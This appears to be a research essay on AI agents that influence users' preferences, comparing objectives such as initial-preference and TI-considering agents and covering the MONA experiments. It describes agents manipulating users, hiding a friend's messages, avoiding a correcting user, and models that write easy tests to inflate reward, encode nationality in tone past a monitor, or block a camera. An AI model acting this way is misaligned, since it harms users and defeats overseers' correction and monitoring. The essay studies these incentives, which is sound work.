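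Designers usually have to worry about more than one kind of influence. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and tested the idea successfully. But with a longer horizon, a recommender may also learn to promote habit-forming content because it increases long-term reward. If addictive content starts to increase reward at a shorter horizon than the one at which clickbait stops doing so, the system will have at least one of the two problems at every horizon. Whether recommenders in use have learned such long-term strategies is an empirical question.

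### Systems that only look short-sighted

A one-step objective may not produce a one-step agent. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked the video with the highest prediction of how long the user would go on watching in that session. Each choice was myopic in form, but watch time depended on everything the system showed afterwards, so the prediction already covered the effects of its later choices.

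Carroll and colleagues argue that retraining turns this into long-horizon planning. Engineers refit the predictor on data from the current system, so it estimates how well the rest of a session will go after each video if that system keeps choosing. Choosing the video with the highest estimate gives an improved system, and the engineers then repeat the process with data from the new system. This is policy iteration, a standard way to solve long-horizon problems. If the estimates are accurate enough, the system ends up making the choices that are best for the whole session.

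Real recommenders depart from this picture because their estimates contain errors, users and content change while the data come in, and engineers often rearrange the recommendations afterwards to add variety. Nobody has established how much these departures weaken the effect. Still, the longest period that a system's metric covers, such as a session or a month of retention, is probably a better guide to its horizon than the number of steps in its explicit plan, which could be much smaller.

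### Making people want what they can have

Some people would say that none of this needs fixing. If an assistant soothes Alice's worries about her diet and she stays content with how she eats, it is not obvious that anyone has lost anything. People have long advised one another to want less, and someone whose desires can't be met might welcome help giving them up.

That person, however, wants the change beforehand. A future-preference agent would make the change whether or not they wanted it, because it counts only the preferences they will have afterwards. So the attractive cases show that some changes of preference are welcome, but they don't support the objective in general. An agent could help with welcome changes simply because the person asked.

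Whether this agent acts well depends largely on whether it is worth creating a desire in order to satisfy it. Someone may think it good for Bob to have what he wants, but see no value in giving him a new want and then fulfilling it. On that view, the 100 points for each video don't compensate for overriding the preference he had. The real-time sum counts a satisfied desire equally whether Bob already had it or the agent produced it. People who judge a life purely by how satisfied it is at each moment will think this correct, but they must then also accept converting Bob, provided that his ratings are accurate.

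How a person's preferences change may also matter. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) discusses people who unconsciously alter their preferences to fit the options they have. The philosopher Jon Elster had argued that this undermines autonomy, and the paper attributes the harm to covert influence, meaning influence whose explanation the person is necessarily unaware of. People decide for themselves to a lesser extent when their preferences are formed this way. By this standard, Alice could decide to stop worrying about her diet without losing autonomy, but an assistant that quietly talked her out of it would wrong her even if she ended up equally content.

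An agent can produce this kind of adaptation by taking options away. Carroll and colleagues describe a robot that helps a person play Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. The person cares about the score and enjoys some jobs more than others, and doing a job makes them like it more. Each dish needs three onions and one plate, so someone who enjoys delivering onions can make three enjoyable deliveries per dish, while someone who enjoys delivering plates can make only one. If the person starts out liking plates, the robot can do better by blocking their way to the plates. The person then delivers onions for the sake of the score, and each delivery moves their taste halfway towards liking only onions. They end up enjoying the game more, although the robot never gave them what they had wanted.

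Later approval is weak evidence in such cases, because the agent caused it. According to Carroll and colleagues, Richard Pettigrew makes this objection to Paul and Sunstein's test and suggests requiring that people endorse a nudge both before and after it. The videos fail this stronger test because natural Bob objects to them. Diana's trainer also fails, because she doesn't want nudges while she is tired. The test therefore rules out some influence that many people would welcome.

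There are also cases in which an agent can't avoid shaping preferences. *Humans are not agents* describes a person who would prefer not to live beyond a hundred, yet every year wants to live another year. Whoever manages their schedule must have them meet one of two philosophers first. One will persuade them to follow the long-term preference, and the other the short-term one. Whichever philosopher they meet first will settle the matter permanently, so the scheduler has no option of inaction to use as a baseline.

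A future-preference agent would choose easily. If it couldn't keep the person alive past a hundred, it would send them to the first philosopher, so that they would be content to die by then. If it could, it might well send them to the second, since every extra year they wanted and got would add to the total preference satisfaction. The person's settled view of their own death would then depend on the state of medicine, because that determines which view is easier to satisfy.

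## What does an agent do if it keeps to the preferences the person had at deployment?

A designer can fix the standard before the agent acts, which stops the agent from picking whichever preferences are easiest to satisfy. An initial-preference agent scores everything by θ_0, the preferences the person had at deployment. It can still change what Bob or Alice wants, but it can't change the preferences it uses to score the result.

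### Reasons to fix the standard

The simplest argument is that θ_0 comes before every action the agent takes, so the agent can't have an instrumental control incentive over it, just as the recommender had none over its user's original opinions. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about an agent's current reward function. The agent might do better if it could tamper with that function, but the function was already in place when the agent chose its action.

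Keeping to the initial preferences also protects commitments. Alice told her assistant to refuse later requests for unhealthy food because she expected to make some. That instruction would be useless if the assistant switched to her latest preferences whenever she made such a request. Keeping to the initial preferences also limits other people's influence. If an advertisement makes Alice want burgers, the assistant still plans her dinners by what she wanted before she saw it.

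A third argument starts from the designer's own position. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, describes a person who cares about long-term goods and short-term pleasures but discounts the pleasures faster. On day t, this person evaluates the future as

Σ (γ_l^τ × L_{t+τ} + γ_s^τ × P_{t+τ}), over all delays τ ≥ 0

where L is the long-term reward on a given day, P is the short-term one, and γ_s is smaller than γ_l. The person starts the calculation afresh each day. They therefore make sensible long-term plans and abandon them when a pleasure comes close. An obvious way to make them consistent is to freeze the calculation as it stands today. In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that this is correct by definition. Someone who follows a utility function and has to design an agent now will usually rate an agent with that same function as the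 best choice.

Armstrong had already pointed out that freezing the person's preferences all but eliminates short-term pleasures. Suppose that γ_l is 0.99 and γ_s is 0.9. Today, a unit of pleasure counts as much as a unit of long-term good. In the frozen calculation, a unit of pleasure thirty days from now counts about 6% as much as a unit of long-term good on the same day, and after sixty days about 0.3%. The agent will soon stop providing pleasures, although the person still wants them as much as before. Armstrong considers choosing a new reward function that would keep roughly the person's current mix of pleasures and long-term goods, which seems closer to what most people would want.

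Kosoy's argument explains why a person would want an agent to keep to the preferences they have today, but tomorrow they could use the same argument for the preferences they have then. So it doesn't show that preferences at deployment have any special authority. The argument is also weaker for someone who wants to stay free to change their mind, because an agent that ignores all their later preferences may not be the best choice by their present ones.

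### Bob from both starting points

In the example of Bob and the conspiracy videos, what the system does depends entirely on Bob's preferences at deployment. If he starts as natural Bob, doing nothing scores higher at every step, so the system leaves him alone regardless of the horizon, unlike a real-time agent.

If Bob starts as influenced Bob, videos score higher, so the system shows him videos forever. Without them, he would have become natural Bob again after one step. Carroll and colleagues also consider what happens if he recovers by chance despite the videos. Natural Bob objects to the next video, but the system still scores by influenced Bob's preferences, so it shows him the video anyway and turns him back into influenced Bob.

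The result is lock-in, in which the agent keeps a person's preferences, or the behaviour they call for, fixed when the person would otherwise have changed. Carroll and colleagues adapted the term from "value lock-in", in which a whole society is stuck with one set of values. They apply it to one person interacting with one system, but note that the two kinds of lock-in could overlap if a system were widespread and people used it for long enough.

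The system gains nothing from keeping Bob influenced, because the ratings in this example apply to its actions, and a video scores 100 by θ_0 whether or not Bob has been influenced. So the system has no instrumental control incentive over his preferences, and his relapse is a side effect. Carroll and colleagues' broader definition counts this as an incentive for influence, because every optimal policy keeps Bob in a state he would have left if the system had not acted. The choice of definition seems unimportant to Bob, since he relapses either way.

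The timing argument is also weaker than it looked, because θ_0 precedes everything this system does to Bob but not everything others have done to him. If a website converted him the week before he bought the system, the system will preserve that conversion. Diana's personal trainer has a milder form of the same problem, since it never nudges her if she was tired when she set it up and always does if she was energised.

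A designer can end up with this objective without weighing any of these arguments. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that personalised assistants optimise for the preferences they have inferred so far, and so fail to allow for changes in the user or society. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose developers learn what a new user approves of, then train it in simulated conversations to maximise that approval over the long run. If the user begins by endorsing unhealthy thought patterns, we might expect the chatbot to encourage them, even if the user was about to start questioning them.

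### Asking again later

Carroll and colleagues warn that the natural remedy, relearning the person's preferences every so often, won't necessarily work, because someone whom the agent has kept in a certain frame of mind may repeat the preferences that go with it.

The remedy could be very slow. Suppose, for illustration, that Bob starts as influenced Bob and that, despite the videos, there is a 1% chance at each step of finding him in his natural state. The designer asks for his preferences every ten steps and gives the system whatever he reports. Whenever influenced Bob answers, he asks for more videos. On average, it takes a hundred rounds of asking, or a thousand steps, before natural Bob answers, whereas Bob would have returned to his natural state in one step if the system had done nothing.

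Relearning works better for changes that the agent's behaviour doesn't hold back. If Alice's taste shifts from salad to soup because of the weather, the assistant will learn this the next time it asks. Relearning works worst where the agent has the most influence, which is also where a designer would most want a check on it. The designer could stop the videos for a while before asking, so that Bob answers from a state the system hasn't maintained. But the designer would then be choosing to consult Bob's state without the videos, and no longer simply keeping to θ_0.

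Relearning can also bring back the incentive that freezing removed. If the system plans beyond the next time it asks for the person's preferences, and scores outcomes by the new answers, it can gain by influencing those answers. If it relearns at every step and plans only by the latest answer, it is a current-preference agent.

### Changing a person to satisfy who they were

Even if the designer never relearns anything, an initial-preference agent can raise its score by changing what a person wants. The person then acts differently, which affects the score, as it did with the contents of Alice's fridge.

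Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Charlie, who always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for. At deployment he aims for 2 and drinks 1. His assistant can do nothing, or persuade him to aim for 3 or 4 by making him more anxious about dehydration. His ratings combine his disappointment at missing his target with the strain of worrying about it.

| | Charlie drinks | Rating by his initial aim | Rating by the aim he then has |
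|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Persuade him to aim for 3 | 2 | 0 | −5 |

The initial-preference agent persuades Charlie to aim for 3, because he then drinks the 2 units he originally wanted. Over ten days at the new level, the agent's score is 0 rather than −10. Charlie's own ratings on those days would total −50 rather than −10.

This is an instrumental control incentive, not a side effect. If the assistant gave the same warnings but Charlie's aim stayed at 2, he would keep drinking 1 unit and the score would be −1. The warnings help only because they change what he wants. Carroll and colleagues say that initial scoring removes "direct" incentives for influence, but this requires that the person's preferences affect the world only through the agent's actions, which isn't true of Charlie.

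The anxiety doesn't count against the plan because it is part of θ, and the agent judges the plan by the θ that Charlie had before he was anxious. A more careful designer could record his anxiety as part of the state, so that it could count against the plan under his initial preferences. That would probably fix this example, but the designer would have to think of every feature of a person's later state of mind that the person would initially have minded. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat implausible, and they class the agent's policy as hard to assess rather than plainly undesirable.

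Their kitchen robot shows the same path leading to lock-in. The person playing Overcooked with it has preferences given by a number θ between 0 and 1, and the reward for a step is

change in game score + θ × (onion delivered) + (1 − θ) × (plate delivered)

where each bracket is 1 if the person makes that delivery and 0 otherwise. A finished dish adds 25 to the game score. Each onion delivered moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

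Suppose the person starts at θ = 0, caring about plates and the game score but not about onions. They explore the far corner of the kitchen and find nothing that interests them. On the way back, they notice that they could help the score with almost no effort by picking up an onion and dropping it in a pot. If they do, θ rises to ½. Delivering the three onions for a dish is then worth 3 × ½ = 1.5 to them and delivering the plate only ½, so they start to prefer working with onions. By their initial preferences, the onions are still worth 0 and the plate 1.

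The robot therefore has a reason to block the person from reaching the first onion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that thirty dishes remain. If the person switches to onions and the robot carries the plates, each dish scores 25 by the initial preferences, or 750 in total. If the robot blocks the onion and the person keeps carrying plates, each dish scores 26. Even if blocking means one fewer dish gets made, the remaining twenty-nine score 754 in total. So the robot would give up a dish that both versions of the person want to stop the person from discovering that they like onions.

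Under real-time or final scoring, the same robot blocked the plates to make the person like onions, but here it blocks the onions to prevent that change. Bob's system gained nothing by locking him in, but this robot does gain, because a person who likes onions behaves differently from one who doesn't. If blocking the onions failed, it would look for other ways to prevent the change.

### Derek becomes a poet

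Derek, the would-be poet in the example adapted from Parfit, isn't pursuing his ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. The best future by his initial preferences is one in which he writes poetry, so an initial-preference agent encourages him until he starts writing. It then encourages him to continue, even though he rates his life as a poet at −10 per step.

The agent changes Derek's preferences away from the ones it is serving. It gains nothing from his unhappiness, but the outcome he rated highest at deployment involves changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues point out that his later ratings could be arbitrarily low. If he rated each step at −1,000 instead of −10, the agent would behave in the same way, because its score doesn't include those ratings. Both versions of the future-preference agent avoid leaving Charlie anxious about his water, and the real-time version leaves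 Derek alone, so on these cases keeping to the initial preferences does worse than the objectives it was meant to improve on.

Derek's ambition did allow for this, since he wanted to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy. Someone who thinks achievements matter more than contentment could say the agent was right to help him start. It is much harder to defend keeping him at it after he has tried the life and wants to stop. People who respect a friend's ambition usually help on the understanding that the friend can give it up. An initial-preference agent doesn't allow this unless the initial preferences specify it.

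### When the first reading is wrong

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows exactly what the person wanted at deployment. In practice, someone has to measure θ_0, and if they get it wrong, the agent will work towards the wrong thing for as long as it runs.

For example, the recommender's trusting user initially rated clickbait above news, so an initial-preference agent shows clickbait at all ten steps and scores 70. The user is disillusioned after the first step, and their ratings at each step add up to only 7, compared with 50 for ten steps of news. The user gave the initial rating because they trusted the headlines and had not yet had a chance to check the content. If the measurement can't separate preferences from beliefs, θ_0 will include that mistake, and later experience can't correct it.

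The measurement may also record the wrong kind of preference. *Constructive Alignment* describes preferences as layered across time horizons and levels of abstraction. Alice has a craving and a commitment, and the case for freezing her preferences depends on the assistant having recorded the commitment. If she set up the assistant on an evening when she craved a burger, it would keep acting on the craving even when she later tried to eat better.

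The preferences recorded at deployment can also be noisy. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They answered 60 questions per session, six of which appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed around 6–20% of the time on average. They changed more often when each patient had several points in their favour. The sessions spanned at most two weeks, so a designer who froze the answers from one session would keep some that the person might have reversed within days.

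Repeating the questions before deployment and taking the most common answer would remove much of the random variation but help less with lasting changes. For participants whose answers and fitted decision models were both unstable, the error rates of models trained to predict their choices rose over time. The questions were about hypothetical strangers rather than the participants' own lives, so the exact rates may not carry over to an assistant like Alice's. Still, the answers were least reliable for difficult trade-offs, where people most need help.

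A designer could let the agent keep learning what θ_0 was and treat Alice's later remarks as evidence about it. If she says the next day that she never meant to rule out birthday cake, that would count as a correction. But the agent then has to tell a correction from a change of mind, and people often use the same words for both. The agent can never discover a mistake about θ_0 if it treats every protest as a change of mind, but it stops protecting her commitments if it treats every protest as a correction.

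In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid and earns reward for pushing objects into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and the mistake is corrected only if the agent passes the user. A TI-considering agent foresees that the correction would make its later self collect diamonds, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent permanently committed to its initial reward function would have no need to avoid the user, because it would keep collecting rocks even after receiving the correction.

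## What does an agent do if it always plans by the person's present preferences?

An agent permanently committed to its first reward function doesn't avoid corrections, but it doesn't act on them either. A designer who wants the agent to act on corrections can use a current-preference agent, which makes a new plan whenever the person's preferences change.

Everitt and colleagues call the general idea current-reward-function optimisation and credit it to Jürgen Schmidhuber. In 2007 he was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. Such a program could score well simply by replacing its reward function with one that gives higher scores. Schmidhuber's solution was to have the program simulate possible futures and rate them all with the reward function it has when it chooses, so that replacing the function doesn't in itself raise a plan's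 score.

The current-preference agent applies the same rule to Alice. It can change her later preferences, but those don't rate the plan.

### Where it departs from initial scoring

At the first decision, Alice's present preferences are her initial ones, so the agent scores the future the same way an initial-preference agent would. The two designs remain equivalent if Alice's preferences never change, or if the agent makes a single plan at the start and carries it out without consulting her again.

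An agent that plans by a person's current preferences can act differently from one that plans by their initial preferences once those preferences change. Suppose that Bob starts as natural Bob and a chance encounter turns him into influenced Bob. An initial-preference system still evaluates outcomes by natural Bob's preferences, so it does nothing, and he is natural again one step later. A current-preference system shows him a video because he now wants one. The video keeps him influenced, so the system shows him another at the next step. Carroll and colleagues give this policy for an agent that replans at every step by the latest preferences.

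To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that at every step something outside the system has a 1% chance of converting Bob. With the initial-preference system, he is influenced for about one step in a hundred. The current-preference system never converts Bob itself, but it makes every outside conversion permanent, so after a hundred steps there is a 63% chance that he has been converted.

The current-preference system treats Bob better if he starts out influenced and recovers by chance. It leaves him alone, while the initial-preference system converts him back. It also treats Derek better once he has become a poet and hates it, because it stops encouraging him. But it still pushes him to become one, because it rates that plan by the ambition he has at the time.

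Another advantage of the current-preference agent is that it never adds together ratings made under different preferences. In the example where both versions of a person prefer inaction by 5 points, the real-time agent interfered because the changed person gave higher ratings to everything. The current-preference agent does nothing at every step, because it compares 5 with 0, or 25 with 20, but never 5 with 20.

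### Keeping a friend away

So far, it has made no difference whether the agent foresees that its later actions will serve the person's later preferences. It matters when something could change those preferences and the agent could prevent the change.

In a constructed case with three steps, Bob is natural at the first step. A friend who believes in the conspiracy theories has a 1/2 chance of converting him just after that step, and no chance later. The system can leave the friend alone, which Bob rates at 10 like any other inaction, or block the friend by hiding their messages, which he rates at −10. The other ratings are the usual ones.

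A TI-considering agent knows that if the friend succeeds, it will spend the last two steps showing Bob videos, because influenced Bob will want them. Natural Bob rates each of those videos at −100. By his preferences, leaving the friend alone is worth

10 + ½ × (10 + 10) + ½ × (−100 − 100) = 10 + 10 − 100 = −80

and blocking the friend is worth −10 + 10 + 10 = 10, so the agent blocks the friend.

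A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will keep serving natural Bob whatever happens. It therefore plans to do nothing at the last two steps even if the friend succeeds. Under this plan, leaving the friend alone is worth 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 and blocking is worth 10, so the agent leaves the friend alone. If Bob is then converted, the agent shows him the videos, which were not part of its plan.

| Agent | Leave the friend alone | Block the friend |
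|---|---|---|
| Initial-preference | 30 | 10 |
| TI-ignoring | 30 | 10 |
| TI-considering | −80 | 10 |
| Real-time | 120 | 10 |

The initial-preference agent makes the same calculation as the TI-ignoring agent, but its forecast is correct because it will do nothing later. The real-time agent prefers that the friend succeed. It could convert Bob itself for a total of 100, but leaving that to the friend is worth 120.

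The TI-considering agent doesn't need a probability as high as 1/2. Blocking costs 20 points at the first step, and a conversion costs 110 points at each later one, because natural Bob gets a video he rates at −100 instead of inaction at 10. With probability p of conversion and n steps still to come, the agent blocks the friend if

110 × p × n > 20

For the agent to block the friend, p has to be above 1/11 with two steps to come, but a p of 1/550 is enough with a hundred. The agent would also block the friend despite a strong objection to the blocking itself. In the three-step case, it would do so even if natural Bob rated losing touch with them at −99.

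All the harm in this calculation comes from videos that the system itself would show, not from the friend. If the system could commit to showing none, Bob could see his friend and the total would be 30. A TI-considering agent that can't make such a commitment protects the person from its own later conduct by controlling who they talk to.

The agent would do the same for influenced Bob. Suppose he is watching videos, and a different friend has a 1/2 chance of talking him out of the conspiracy theories after the first step. Leaving this friend alone is worth 100 + 100 − 100 = 100 by influenced Bob's preferences. If showing a video while blocking the friend rates 80, blocking is worth 80 + 100 + 100 = 280. The agent therefore does better by blocking the friend who might have helped Bob, and so locks in whichever preferences it happens to find.

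### The diagrams and what they rule out

Everitt and colleagues draw the TI-considering agent as a series of separate agents, one for each decision, because each decision may serve different preferences. With Bob's preferences in place of the agent's reward function, one path in the diagram is

first action → later preferences → later action → later situation → score by the first preferences

In the friend example, blocking affects what Bob will want and therefore what the system will show him, and the result is evaluated by natural Bob's preferences. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will want to preserve their goals for this reason. The argument assumes that the agent takes the change in its later behaviour into account.

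The diagram for the TI-ignoring agent contains only one agent, which chooses every action to serve the first preferences. Arrows still lead into the later preferences, since the agent's actions can affect them, but no path leads from them to the score. The later situations are hypothetical, because the real later actions will serve whatever the person wants at that time. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same technique to build agents that people can safely interrupt. Such an agent plans as if nobody would interrupt it, so it gains nothing by preventing an interruption.

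Each diagram leaves out some arrows, which amounts to making assumptions. There are three:

- *Private*: preferences affect the world only through the agent's actions, so no arrow runs from them to the situation. Charlie's water target fails this test because it changes how much he drinks.
- *Uninformative*: once the agent knows the situation and its own action, the person's preferences reveal nothing more about what will happen next.
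- *State-based*: the rating of a step depends on the situation at that step, and not on the preferences the person has by then.

Under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have concerning later preferences is to preserve them (Claim 2). If preferences are private and state-based, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence them (Claim 3). Both claims rest on missing paths, so they hold for any numerical values. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved related theorems in 2016.

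"Preserve" has a fairly weak meaning here: the agent needs the policies that are best by the later preferences to be among those that are best by the present ones. For example, a TI-considering dinner assistant has a reason to interfere with a change in Alice's preferences only if the change would make it serve her a different dinner, so it has no reason to stop her from coming to like salad twice as much or taking up the violin.

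One assumption is that a program's reward function is private. If it isn't, the program might change it to convince others that it will cooperate. Another is that preferences are uninformative. If they are informative, a TI-considering agent may try to change them because the user's reaction could reveal something useful. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't need the second assumption, because it plans as if its later selves would never observe the later preferences.

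The state-based assumption is doubtful for people. Alice may want to become someone who enjoys vegetables, not just to eat them. If her present rating of next month depends on what she will want by then, her later preferences directly affect the score. Both kinds of agent could then gain by changing her in the way she hopes. She might welcome that, but it would no longer be true that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to change people.

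### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare these agents in their grid with the mistaken reward function. At each step, the agent earns

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

where each Θ is a setting of +1 or −1. Besides the user, who corrects both settings when the agent passes, there are two tiles that flip a setting each time the agent stands on one.

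| Agent | What it does about its settings | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Changes both to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user | Diamonds |

These results describe optimal agents and don't come from training runs. The standard agent is a future-preference agent. It evaluates outcomes by the settings of two switches, so it sets them to make everything count as good. Unlike the TI-considering agent, the TI-ignoring agent sees no disadvantage in being corrected, because it plans as if it would collect rocks with or without the correction.

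The TI-ignoring agent doesn't look for the user. It starts with a wall to its right and the user directly below, so the shortest way to the rocks crosses the user's tile. If the user were in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks. It accepts corrections that reach it, but it doesn't try to find out what the user wants.

The grid also makes the choice between the two designs look easier than it is, because the user in it is defined to be right and the agent should therefore accept the correction. Everitt and colleagues say that the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Alice's preferences can change because she has thought about her health or because she saw an advertisement. In both cases, the TI-considering agent resists the change and the TI-ignoring agent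 goes along with it.

A designer may choose between a TI-considering and a TI-ignoring agent without noticing. A TI-considering agent plans backwards from the last action. It finds the best last action for every possible situation and every possible θ, then the best action before that, given what it will do afterwards, and so on to the present. This requires a model of how Alice's preferences change. A TI-ignoring agent is simpler because it only needs to find the best plan by her present preferences.

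Systems that learn by trial and error don't explicitly plan in either way, but they can still end up closer to one design. The SARSA algorithm values an action partly by the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA may therefore be naturally TI-considering, and Q-learning naturally TI-ignoring.

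### No reason to change people, and no reason to be careful

The TI-ignoring design seems the better of the two for an assistant that deals with Alice every day. It doesn't hide her friends' messages, and it gains nothing by making her easier to please. But it also has no reason to avoid changing her preferences, and if it does change them, it then serves the new ones.

In the clickbait example, a TI-ignoring recommender alternates between clickbait and news, as the one-step agent did, and does no better. Planning ten steps ahead makes no difference, because the plan leaves out the user's disillusionment.

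The user in that example recovers, but the effects can build up when each change leads to another. Suppose someone likes mildly partisan articles, and reading them makes slightly more partisan ones appealing. A TI-ignoring system shows the mild articles because the user likes them now, then the more partisan ones once the user likes those. After a year, the user may read things they would have refused at the start, although the system gained nothing by changing the user's preferences. An initial-preference system would have kept showing the mild articles.

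The agent can also waste its own work. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that moves rocks into the goal area and later has to take them out to make room for diamonds. Alice's rotting vegetables are the same kind of waste. A TI-ignoring assistant may buy a year's gym membership on a day when she feels keen, then arrange to cancel it a week later. It doesn't account for whether she usually loses interest, because its plan assumes that her interest will last.

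### Approving actions in advance

An agent doesn't have to do the forecasting itself. It could ask the person how good an action looks, given where they expect it to lead. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action that their overseer would rate most highly. *MONA*, the training method with short-sighted optimisation, has a similar aim. The agent's reward for taking action a in situation s is

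r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training maximises this sum one step at a time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would also get credit for all the rewards that followed, and so could learn any plan that raised them. Here the only long-term plans that training rewards are those the overseer expects to work.

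If Alice is the overseer and rates each action just before the assistant takes it, r_A is her view of the future by her present preferences. The method is then a practical approach similar to current-preference scoring, except that she decides how to allow for her later changes of mind. On Monday, she might turn down a week's worth of vegetables because she knows her preferences tend to change by Friday. She can also object to what an action would do to her, which a rating of situations alone can't express. For example, Natural Bob could reject a video because it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Approval can therefore provide some of the care that the TI-ignoring agent lacks, as long as the person foresees the change.

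*MONA* lets the designer write the approval function by hand or train a model on ratings people have already given. But an assistant that relies on last year's ratings serves last year's preferences, so it is closer to an initial-preference agent.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the method in three settings. In each, the agent can use an early action to distort how a later one is scored or monitored, though none involves a person whose preferences change. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code and gets more reward the more of those tests the code passes. Another language model checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover the whole problem. So the agent helps set the standard for its own later work, much as a recommender can affect the tastes of the person who will judge its next recommendation.

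With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its code got high rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Models trained with *MONA* on the same rewards scored lower on their own tests but better on the separate ones. Each method had ten runs. Both kinds of model tried the easy tests during training, but only ordinary training rewarded the test-writing step for making the coding step easier.

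The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected what it explored and learned, so the experiment is better evidence about what each method rewards than about how often such cheating would arise.

In the second setting, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described an English teacher's application more doubtfully than a Welsh teacher's with identical finances. The model trained with *MONA* did about as well as is possible without using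 nationality, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers changed the nationality on the form.

A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the first model may have hidden this information for another reason. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded such mentions, and the model still hid the information. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The result is stronger evidence for the claim about two-step plans than for the claim that the model learned to evade the monitor.

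The third setting is a grid with two blocks, in which an agent earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead obstructs the camera and pushes in both blocks. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushes in one block, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, there were horizons at which it performed well without obstructing the camera. The approval came from a policy that already behaved correctly, so the experiment tests a good overseer who makes random errors, not one who is consistently wrong.

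A variation on the loan task matters more for an assistant like Alice's. The researchers passed each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and used the resulting loan decision as the approval, instead of asking whether the summary looked good. The model soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again, although it was still optimising only one step. When approval depends on outcomes, the agent can raise it by affecting those outcomes. If Alice's assistant counted her satisfaction at the end of the week as approval for Monday's actions, it could gain approval by changing what satisfied her.

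Because of this restriction, an assistant trained by approval will miss good plans that Alice can't recognise in advance. For example, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once made a move that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have rated it as a blunder, so an agent trained with *MONA* would probably not have learned it. In 2025, the researchers thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and meant it for much more capable ones.

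It also does not prevent manipulation within a single step. The agent still has an instrumental control incentive over the approval, so it gains by making an action look better than it is. The researchers allow the agent to explain its action before the overseer rates it, but warn that this makes such manipulation more likely. If the person's preferences can change, the explanation may also change them. For example, if Alice hears a persuasive case for the burger before she rates it, she may be rating it by preferences the assistant has just produced.

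## How far do results about agents that rewrite their own goals carry over to human preferences?

If an assistant persuades Alice before she rates its proposal, it has helped shape the preferences she uses to rate it. Researchers first encountered this problem in programs that could rewrite their own goals, and the TI-considering and TI-ignoring designs both come from that work. Its main results are theorems, so how far they carry over to Alice's preferences depends on which of their assumptions still hold.

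### From the Gödel machine to a proof

Schmidhuber's self-rewriting program, the Gödel machine, changes its code only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility, as measured by its present utility function. Omohundro's argument that agents will want to preserve their goals was more general and contained no mathematics.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of this argument. In his model, a policy takes the history so far and returns both the next action and the policy that will choose the action after that. The agent picks the pair with the highest expected discounted utility, and changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Proposition 4 is that such an agent always keeps its current policy. It would switch only if another policy scored strictly higher after at least one possible observation, and none can, because the agent by definition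 already chooses the best action and successor after every observation.

The agent changes itself only if the change is a strict improvement, so it stays as it is when changing and not changing are equally good. Hibbard finds this reasonable because self-modification takes effort. The Gödel machine has a similar rule. But the rule can hide that an agent has no reason to stay as it is.

### The 2016 model

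Everitt, Filan and colleagues let the agent modify itself at every step. Its action has two parts:

a_t = (ǎ_t, u_{t+1})

At each step t, the agent chooses an action ǎ_t in the world and the utility function u_{t+1} it will have next. It can keep its current utility function by choosing u_{t+1} = u_t. In a second version of the model, it chooses its next policy directly. Each utility function assigns the history so far a number between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ.

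In the model, the agent can modify itself in any way at any time. This overstates what real systems can do, but an agent that declines to modify itself when it has every option would also decline with fewer. Accidents also count as self-modification if they change how the agent will act, as when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer.

The theorems require modification independence, meaning that neither the agent's predictions about the world nor its utility functions may depend on which modifications it has made. Everitt and colleagues later split this assumption into three, namely that preferences are private, uninformative and state-based.

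Write h_k for the history up to and including step k. An agent deciding at step t can then add up utility over all steps k ≥ t in one of these ways:

- *Hedonistic*: Σ γ^(k−t) u_{k+1}(h_k), so the utility function the agent has just after each step rates that step.
- *Ignorant*: Σ γ^(k−t) u_t(h_k), with all later actions drawn from the agent's present policy.
- *Realistic*: Σ γ^(k−t) u_t(h_k), with each later action drawn from the policy then in force.

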